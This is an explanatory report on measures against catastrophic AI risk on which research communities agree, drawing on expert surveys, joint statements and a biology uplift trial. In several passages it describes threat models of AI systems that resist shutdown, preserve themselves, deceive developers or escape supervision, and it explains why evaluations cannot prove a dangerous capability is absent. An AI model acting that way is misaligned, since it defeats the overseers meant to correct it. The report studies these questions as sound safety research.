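# Measures against catastrophic AI risk on which different research communities agree

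## Which research communities are meant, and what counts as agreement between them?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass deaths, losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers disagree about how large this risk is and where it would come from. Some worry most about a criminal or a state using an AI model to make a biological weapon, and some about a system its developers can no longer control. Others think both scenarios distract from the damage AI already does. Yet people on most sides have come to support similar policies, such as outside testing of models, licences, legal liability for developers, control over computing power, and incident reporting. These policies apply mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the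 time.

### The communities

AI safety researchers work mainly on severe misuse of advanced AI and on loss of control over it. They most fear a capable system that pursues goals nobody intended and that people cannot correct or switch off. Their remedies are mostly technical, such as training methods that give a system the right goals and tests for dangerous abilities, with slowing development as the fallback.

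AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms from AI already in use, including discrimination, surveillance and effects on labour. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes critical scholars who hold that the most urgent risks are already here and grow out of inequalities of power. This group inherited three measures from the study of biased algorithms and the social study of science: disclosure of training data, impact assessments and a say for the people a system affects.

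Machine-learning scientists, who build the systems, have never held a common view. Baum (2018) writes in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that after early predictions of human-level machines failed, most of them turned to narrow applications and came to see talk of the distant future as a threat to the field's respectability. Others now fear the systems they helped to make possible. A group of leading AI scientists, whose proposals the University of Oxford summarised, wants developers to present a "safety case", an argued demonstration of safety borrowed from safety engineering and used in aviation. The group also wants governments to be able to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

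Legal scholars and economists tend to see AI as another industry in which developers collect the profits while outsiders bear part of the losses, a problem their fields already address with liability, insurance and regulation. Security and arms-control specialists fear the spread of dangerous capabilities and a race between states, and they favor export controls, inspections and negotiated limits.

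Much of the argument about agreement concerns safety and ethics researchers, who seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a network analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But co-authorship is a poor guide to policy views, since people who never write together may still want the same law. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) maps 3,555 papers and also reports a persistent divide, but it identifies several research problems that both groups study.

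### The dispute over the pause letter

The dispute over whether to focus on current or future harms from AI began before chatbots made it famous. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that warnings about superintelligent machines distracted from the sexism and racism that developers were building into current systems. Baum quotes her as representative of a wider backlash.

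The divide between researchers concerned with catastrophic risk and those concerned with present harms hardened in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, did not welcome the citation. In their reply, which the Distributed AI Research Institute posted as DAIR (2023), they accused the signatories of spreading fear about imaginary "powerful digital minds"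 while ignoring exploited workers, data theft, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

A one-sentence statement published two months later ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), which did not reassure critics who already suspected that talk of extinction served the companies' interests.

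The remedies in the two March documents overlap more than their tone suggests. Besides the pause, the letter's signatories wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. The four critics endorsed watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021, and wanted companies to be accountable for their products' output. But they also wanted companies to disclose training data and model architectures, and they wanted migrants, artists and gig workers to have a voice in decisions, whereas the letter's signatories wanted independent experts to audit safety protocols. An "AI transparency law" could therefore satisfy one side and give the other almost nothing it wanted.

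Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, start from this exchange and argue that dividing researchers into two camps is too simple. They accept that the groups differ. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this is impossible or negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to many others, including about urgency, money and whether the other side is sincere. Safety researchers also tend to give more weight to the welfare of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give more weight to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

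On other questions, however, people within either group may disagree, such as over the risks of openly released models or how much control individuals should have over AI systems. Accelerationists, who want faster progress, belong to neither group, and often neither do security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries. Bristow and colleagues add that the extinction narrative has commercial value, because it advertises the power of the product and can encourage rules that burden smaller competitors. This complicates any search for agreement, because when a company and a safety researcher back the same licence, an ethics researcher may count the company's support as a reason to oppose it. The essay draws heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts. It is a good guide to the arguments people are making, but it does not show how many people hold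 each of them.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree that something should be done while disagreeing on why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how this works in law. The participants in a legal controversy agree on the outcome and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges may hold the same police search unlawful even though one cares about privacy and the other about property.

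People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, which helps people write a constitution, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices, which helps them live under one. Abstract agreement is common in AI policy. Nearly everyone favours "responsible" AI, but a law that required only that would be too vague to comply with.

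In 2021 scholars of AI policy proposed the method for their own divided field. They said it should be used only when the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known product of such an agreement. They used the history of three earlier technologies to show the benefits of unity. Nanotechnology researchers argued publicly in the Drexler–Smalley debate of 2003, which left people with a caricature of the field and may have reduced its members' political influence. Biologists who worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for their research. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and persuaded officials, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

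These cases are a better argument for unity than for agreement without shared reasons. The missile scientists shared a new theory of how nuclear deterrence works, and they spread it among officials along with the policy. The proposal's advocates also acknowledge its dangers. Parties who never examined their differences do not know where their agreement ends, and it may break down when a new question arises. A quick deal on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. Calling for such a deal also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some would dispute. The worst outcome would be a careless agreement on vague principles, which would discourage open argument without producing a usable rule.

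### Two lists of common measures

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page document from 2023, for example, takes two of its three proposals from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, a centre of AI ethics research. The Center had also issued the extinction statement, whereas Gebru, one of the pause letter's four critics, helped lead the work on the brief.

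The page gives a reason from each side for every proposal. Legal liability would help redress misinformation and algorithmic bias, and would also push companies to prioritize safety from the start. Closer regulation throughout a product's life, including its training data, would counter bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. For safety researchers, the benefits are that it might prevent a system from learning the wrong goal and would slow research they consider dangerously fast. The last proposal, human oversight of automated decisions, came from the draft of the European Union's AI Act. A person who can overrule the machine may catch a biased decision, and may also be able to shut down a hazardous system.

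The Center for AI Safety quoted the AI Now Institute, not the other way around, and this doesn't show that AI Now accepted the reasons now attached to its proposals. AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, was openly suspicious of licensing. In The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would leave licensed companies free of real liability.

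Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, offered a longer list, with a political motive. While the two camps fought each other, they argued, technology companies and investors were winning over Washington. They proposed that both should campaign for

- more AI expertise and regulatory capacity in government;
- research into how to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
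- third-party audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors, as in financial accounting;
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate;
- disclosure of training data, internal test results and risk management;
- a clear allocation of liability.

The list does not include licences or controls on chips. It is based on the two analysts' research and their conversations with advocates, not on a survey of experts. Still, the omissions fit Myers West's objection and suggest that agreement comes more easily on measures that produce information or assign responsibility than on measures that forbid something. One exception is Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), which asked Congress for a licensing regime that would test models for discrimination as well as loss of control, and would refuse permission unless the developer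 could show that the system was fair, safe and reliable.

### The measures

| Measure | What it is | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations and third-party audits | A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, that bears on severe harm. In a third-party audit, a body that the developer does not control examines its models or practices. | Before release and during use |
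| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without a regulator's prior permission. | Before training or release |
| Tort liability | Whoever harms others has a duty to pay for it, and lawsuits enforce that duty. | After harm, though the prospect of paying acts earlier |
| Compute governance | Governments use control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or limit AI development. | Mostly before and during training |
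| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Developers report failures to a public body, and the law shields employees who reveal dangers. | After a failure or warning sign, ideally before a worse one |

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Specialists count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

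A licensing authority has to recognise a dangerous model before it has hurt anyone. Under tort law, the developer makes that judgement, and a court reviews it later, with the accident as evidence. Tort law requires less foresight from officials, but it works only if victims can sue, the cause of the harm can be proved, and the defendant has enough money. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter such a company. A catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would put most companies in that position.

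### Support, robustness and effect

A robust measure is one worth having under several different accounts of the danger. The clearest attempt to find such measures came from two groups of writers who disagree about almost everything in AI's long-term future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, think AI could transform the world within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did. The forecasters' organisation, the AI Futures Project, called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the five and their co-author Nicholas Carlini backed mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger whistleblower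 protection, among other steps they considered sensible "in any possible future world". They agree less about the more distant future. The forecasters expect that most ways of controlling AI will fail once systems far surpass people, unless researchers first work out how to give them the right goals.

Advocates often conflate three claims about a measure: that people support it, that it would help under many accounts of the danger, and that it works. A survey can show that researchers in every community favour third-party audits, but not that they have the same audit in mind. An inspection of training data for racial bias, for example, will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. An audit broad enough to cover both would be designed to help under either account of the danger, but it could still fail in practice if the auditors' tests were poor. Arnold and Toner, who recommend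 audits, describe current techniques for measuring AI risk as rudimentary by the standards of other sciences.

A measure can also work without being robust. For example, a compute threshold might reliably bring every very large model to a regulator's attention but do nothing about a small model that screens job applicants unfairly. Wide support also doesn't make a measure more likely to work, since a proposal may be popular partly because its supporters have not yet had to settle the details.

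## How strong is the evidence that the communities agree?

Several surveys since 2023 appear to show near-unanimity among experts. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that 98% of respondents wanted leading AI companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and to commission third-party audits. But few participants in these surveys work on AI ethics, and the two surveys with the longest lists of measures left out licensing and liability. Support for some measures is therefore well documented, but there is little evidence either way for others.

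### Support for testing, audits and reporting

Schuett and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sent out their questionnaire in late April 2023, a month after the pause letter. They invited 92 experts, and 51 responded. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

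On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a given statement, and fewer than 5% of ratings expressed disagreement. Risk assessments before release (mean 1.90), tests for dangerous capabilities (1.88) and third-party model audits (1.80) were among the most popular measures. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs had 96% support, and even pausing development if a model showed "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" had 92%. The only statement without majority support was that labs should notify one another before they deploy powerful models. Because respondents supported almost every measure, the results are of little help in setting priorities.

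Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked a more demanding question: would a measure reduce a particular risk? They recruited 76 experts from AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. The experts rated 27 measures against four risks that the European Union's AI Act describes as systemic:

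- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattack;
- damage to elections and public debate;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and other serious threats to public health;
- harmful bias and discrimination.

Uuk and colleagues found the most support for incident reporting, which they combined with the sharing of security information as a single item. Depending on the risk, 70–91% of respondents agreed that it would be effective. The figures were 70–86% for risk assessments before release, 62–87% for third-party audits before release, and 66–75% for whistleblower protection. When respondents had to choose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included audits.

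Uuk and colleagues pooled the ratings of all their experts, so these ranges show how support varied between four kinds of danger, not between four communities. They are therefore better evidence that a measure is robust, meaning that support for it holds across the four dangers, than that safety and ethics researchers agree about it. The lowest figure in each range matters most for robustness, and by that standard whistleblower protection (66%) does slightly better than audits (62%), although audits have the higher peak. Support for filtering what users type and what a model returns is less robust, ranging from 51% to 84%. Respondents commented that malicious code or a viral genome is easier to recognise than a subtly biased answer, which helps to explain the gap.

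### Who answered

Both teams hand-picked the people they invited. Schuett and colleagues looked for experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, and they rated the statements higher on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people from think tanks and non-profits (1.36). This does not show that the industry consents, because the team chose company employees for their knowledge of safety and governance. An executive who has to weigh a delay against a competitor's release might answer differently.

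Uuk and colleagues surveyed more fields, but unevenly. About 29 of their respondents (38%) came from AI safety and about 14 (18%) from discrimination and bias, while only 8% came from industry. Three-quarters of the 303 people they approached did not complete the survey, including 29 who started it. The team reports particularly strong consensus across its expert groups on audits, incident reporting and risk assessments. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that the agreement extends to people who study discrimination. But 14 people are too few to represent a field, and researchers who consider the subject of "systemic risk" a distraction may have been the least likely to reply.

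The two surveys are also less independent than they look, because the second partly repeats the views of the same professional network. Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel are on both published lists of respondents, and more people may have answered both surveys, since some participants withheld their names. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers. Three of the six people who wrote the later paper worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter.

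The survey in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, drew more on ordinary machine-learning researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Respondents rated statements about AI and its risks rather than policies, so the results cannot show support for any measure, but they do show how much disagreement there is despite which a common policy would need to win support.

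Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off. Those in the other expect advanced systems to act as agents that try to preserve themselves. Safety researchers rejected the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", with an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics were close to neutral at 2.93. The gap was as wide on whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, with averages of 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

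Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least one in five must have held both views. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and industry staff rejected this claim more firmly than safety researchers did. This resembles an incompletely theorized agreement, but researchers can approve of safety work without giving anything up, whereas a licence or an audit could delay their own projects.

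Field attributes much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas, and Field recommends that safety advocates begin by explaining them. But the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about a problem are more likely to read about it. In that case, better explanations would change few minds, and the communities would have to agree on policy while still disagreeing about the danger.

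### What the questions took for granted

Vague wording probably raised the scores in the 2023 survey, as Schuett and colleagues say. For example, the 92% who favoured a pause did not have to decide which capabilities would be "sufficiently dangerous", or who would make that judgement. The statements also didn't specify a date, so one respondent may have meant that companies should adopt a practice immediately, and another that they should do so once AGI is close.

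Uuk and colleagues described their measures in more detail, but asked respondents to assume that each would be legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This was a reasonable way to separate the value of an idea from the quality of its execution, but it means that the 87% agreement on the value of audits, the highest figure for any of the four risks, refers to audits that work as intended. Several respondents objected that too much depended on these assumptions. The team warns that its percentages are not endorsements, because someone may believe that a measure would reduce a risk and still think it too expensive. Its finding that at least 91% of respondents considered each measure technically feasible is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts everyone who did not mark the measure as "not feasible".

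A European panel worried about competent enforcement. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 experts in two rounds in 2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires designed to bring out disagreements rather than remove them. The panel consisted mainly of academics, EU policymakers and people from think tanks and non-profits, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second. 84% rated sufficient resources for enforcement as important for keeping the AI Act useful as technology changes. 61% said the same about a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology, which EU legislators have long regarded as the way to make a law last.

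All these figures reflect opinions, and nobody had yet tried most of the measures at scale. Uuk and colleagues call for the missing data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

### Joint statements and government practice

People who sign a joint statement endorse a package of measures, whereas a survey records opinions on each measure separately. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes an unusually complete package, including the safety cases described earlier. Its 25 signatories include pioneers of modern AI, legal and policy scholars, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four academics at Chinese universities.

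The signatories want governments to require incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration of frontier systems, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. They also want outside auditors to be able to examine a model's inner workings from the start of its development, and developers to be legally accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They are more cautious about licensing, writing that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as those that could escape human control, and should now build the capacity to do so.

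This conditional form helps explain how 25 people could agree. Bengio and colleagues favour rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects no dangerous system for decades can accept such a rule because they do not expect it to apply soon. But the disagreement returns when officials have to choose the capability that triggers the rule, or when a developer denies that its model has reached it.

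The statement is limited evidence about the wider field. It does not show how strongly each signatory supports each proposal, or how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign. None of the four critics who answered the pause letter is among the 25 signatories. Two signatories, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield, had already taken part in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The signatories also acknowledge a lack of consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them.

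Governments have also moved towards some of these measures, including those of the United States and China, despite their rivalry. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished in July 2026, describes four fears that officials in both countries share: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also reports similar compute thresholds, of around 10²⁶ FLOP, in a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill.

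The article treats testing before release as the strongest point of agreement, but American and Chinese arrangements differ. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before releasing it. The order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, and national standards take a similar approach. A voluntary American scheme and a Chinese laboratory's own rule are not a common standard, but they would give negotiators a practical starting point.

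The article is also advocacy. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, which wants an international compact on extreme AI risks. Its list of shared fears omits discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, so even complete agreement between the US and China on the four dangers it lists would do little to reconcile safety researchers with ethics researchers.

### Does support fall as the state gains power?

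In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 96% of respondents wanted labs to report incidents to governments and other labs, 78% wanted them to register large training runs with a state body, and 73% wanted them to notify such a body before deploying a powerful model. Support for notification before deployment averaged only 0.90 on a scale from -2 to 2. It averaged 0.55 among lab employees and 1.45 among academics, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

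But these statements only require companies to pass on information, and none would allow a government to forbid anything. Some statements that did not involve the state scored even lower, such as notifying other labs (0.44) and letting researchers from other labs examine a model before release (0.72). Respondents may have been less worried about state power than about having to disclose plans and products early to anyone. Schuett and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak support for registration. They deliberately did not say which state body would receive the information, and respondents may have been unsure which one would be suitable.

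The strong support for a pause suggests the same. Halting development would burden a company far more than notifying an official, yet it was much more popular, perhaps because the statement seemed to leave the decision with the company. Even so, lab employees supported it less (1.36) than academics and people from civil society (both 1.91), though again the difference was not statistically significant.

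Uuk and colleagues asked about a measure closer to a real transfer of power. An outside body, such as a regulator or standards organisation, would set limits on risk or capability, and a company whose model crossed them would have to stop developing and deploying it immediately. Between 51% and 78% of respondents thought this would be effective, compared with 70–91% for incident reporting. Respondents were asked to assume that every measure was legally required, so compulsion alone cannot explain the difference. Their comments were mostly about whether the limits would work. They doubted that anyone could define a limit for bias or damage to democracy, and that companies under competitive pressure would stop.

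In the European panel, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on self-regulation by industry, but the panel was divided over direct limits on the technology. A majority of 58% agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI. Ojanen and colleagues classed this as no consensus because their lowest category of consensus began at 60%. Only 19 people answered, so one more vote in favour would have changed the label. Asked about severe restrictions on larger and more capable models for safety reasons, 48% considered them desirable and 24% undesirable, while 46% thought they were unlikely to happen.

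Many of these experts also had different reasons for wanting control over compute. When they chose up to three prominent risks to democratic societies, 55% named the concentration of power in AI companies and 23% named the safety and security of advanced systems. An expert who wants to end the dominance of a few American companies over chips and data centres might therefore support the same regulation as someone who fears losing control of an AI system. They could later disagree over its details, for example if the safest arrangement seemed to be a handful of large, closely watched companies.

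Overall, the surveys show broader support for making companies disclose information than for limiting what they may build. They do not show that state power is the reason for this difference. To test that, researchers would have to keep the measure the same and vary the state's role, for instance by asking the same people about a voluntary audit, a compulsory audit, and an audit that a model must pass before release.

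### Ranking the measures by documented support

The table orders the measures by how many of these sources cover them, how much support the sources found, and how consistent that support is across different risks, not by how well the measures work.

| Measure | Schuett and colleagues: labs should do it | Uuk and colleagues: it would reduce risk | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 96% | 70–91% | Bengio and colleagues want it to be compulsory |
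| Risk assessments before release | 98% | 70–86% | Bengio and colleagues want much stricter, compulsory ones |
| Third-party audits before release | 98% | 62–87% | Bengio and colleagues want auditors to have access from the start of development |
| Whistleblower protection | Not asked | 66–75% | Bengio and colleagues want it to be compulsory |
| Compute governance | 78%, for registering large training runs | Registration rated, but not among the eight priority measures | 58% of the panel that Ojanen and colleagues questioned favour regulating chips and computing power |
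| Tort liability | Not asked | Not rated; suggested by respondents | Bengio and colleagues support it for foreseeable, preventable harm |
| Licensing | Not asked | Not rated; suggested by respondents | Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems |

The differences among the first three measures are too small to mean much in samples of 51 and 76. Incident reporting comes first because its support never fell below 70% in either survey. Aviation offers a working model, which may explain that support. Whistleblower protection might have ranked higher if Schuett and colleagues had included it in their 50 statements, as one respondent proposed.

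Support for compute governance depends heavily on the specific measure. With registration, a government learns that a training run is about to happen, while a limit on chips or model size could prevent the run. Respondents who favour registration would not necessarily accept a limit, and the European panel's divided answers suggest that many would not.

The pause letter and both lists of common measures include liability, but neither of the two large surveys of measures tested it. The European panel came closest, when Ojanen and colleagues asked whether the EU should concentrate on adapting existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI, such as a proposed directive on liability. The panel leaned towards adapting existing laws, but respondents still considered the directive or something like it an important addition. Their answers show some interest in liability, but don't settle what developers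 should have to pay for or whether victims would need to prove negligence.

Licensing comes last because neither large survey included it, so its rank doesn't show that experts oppose it. Some of the public positions described earlier favour licensing and others oppose it. Support would probably depend on details that a general survey question would leave out, above all which models would need a licence and what a developer would have to prove to get one.

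## What can safety evaluations establish, and what can they not?

Almost all the surveyed experts wanted AI companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities. These safety evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they provide much weaker evidence that a model lacks one. They also protect people only if someone has to act on the results.

### From a threat to a decision

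An evaluation begins with a threat described in enough detail to test. For example, a person with no laboratory training might use a chatbot to help make a dangerous virus. Evaluators cannot let anyone try this, so they choose a stand-in they can measure safely, such as a written exam in virology or laboratory work with a harmless virus. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. This may mean switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, giving the model software tools, improving the instructions and allowing many attempts. Next they compare the result with a threshold, ideally one they set in advance. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

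A mistake at any step can make the result misleading. An exam may test knowledge that is of little use in a laboratory. If the evaluators are poor at drawing out a model's abilities, they will underestimate what a determined user could do with it. And a company that sets its threshold after seeing the score can set it just above that score.

Companies nevertheless rely on evaluation results for important decisions. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that they help determine whether a model is ready for use, which safeguards it needs and what its next round of safety training should cover. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

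A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. A test of tendency (or "propensity") measures what the model does in a given situation, such as when a user asks about the right dose of a drug. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that has it with a group that does not. Anthropic reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of tendency, whereas many policy proposals use it for all three.

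The choice of test depends on the danger. Assessing the risk of terrorism requires capability tests and uplift trials, because the intent to cause harm comes from the terrorist. Assessing the risk of loss of control also requires testing a model's tendencies, such as whether it would try to deceive its developers or escape their supervision. Researchers who study discrimination need to test tendencies too, such as how a model treats job applicants in ordinary use.

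### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they call the largest and longest such trial of novices doing complex tasks in a physical biology laboratory. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

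The team randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet but no AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

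The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

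Other results favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the procedures. Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their best guess is therefore that AI helps modestly, but the interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

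The trial was also too small, because the tasks proved harder than the team had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

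Still, the trial shows that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, since only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. It also shows that a written exam can be misleading. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

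The trial cannot show what later models can do. Even while it was running, participants gained access to newer models, GPT-5 in early August and Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The results of any trial that takes this long will mostly be about models that their developers have already replaced.

The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot rule out success by people more skilled or persistent than its participants. It also did not test a complete project, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory or acquire their own materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. A trial measures the average effect on a group, but the worst case matters most here because a catastrophe might require only one success.

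Even a precise answer would have left a policy question open, because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is "meaningful". People could agree that a model made success 1.4 times as likely and still disagree about whether it was safe to release.

### Why a clean result proves so little

A single success in a test, such as breaking into a well-protected computer, shows that a model is capable of the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw it out. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so they may have missed some of the available help. The team could not tell whether they had, since people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

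Chance also limits what evaluations can establish. Suppose evaluators test a model's tendency to behave harmfully in 300 independent runs and observe no harmful behaviour. If the true rate of harmful behaviour is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If people then use the model a million times in similar situations, a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures.

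A model that fails once in a thousand uses would pass this test about three times in four. Evaluators can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs without a failure. They would need about three million such runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. That many runs may be feasible for short conversations that a computer can grade, but hardly for eight-week laboratory trials.

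The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Users will give the model instructions that no evaluator thought of, and some will deliberately look for its weaknesses. Running the same 300 prompts ten more times would not help much with this problem.

Tests of capability can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range. Evaluators can still give a minimum time horizon for such a model, but they can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold of, say, 100 hours. They need longer tasks, which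 take more time and money to build and check against human performance.

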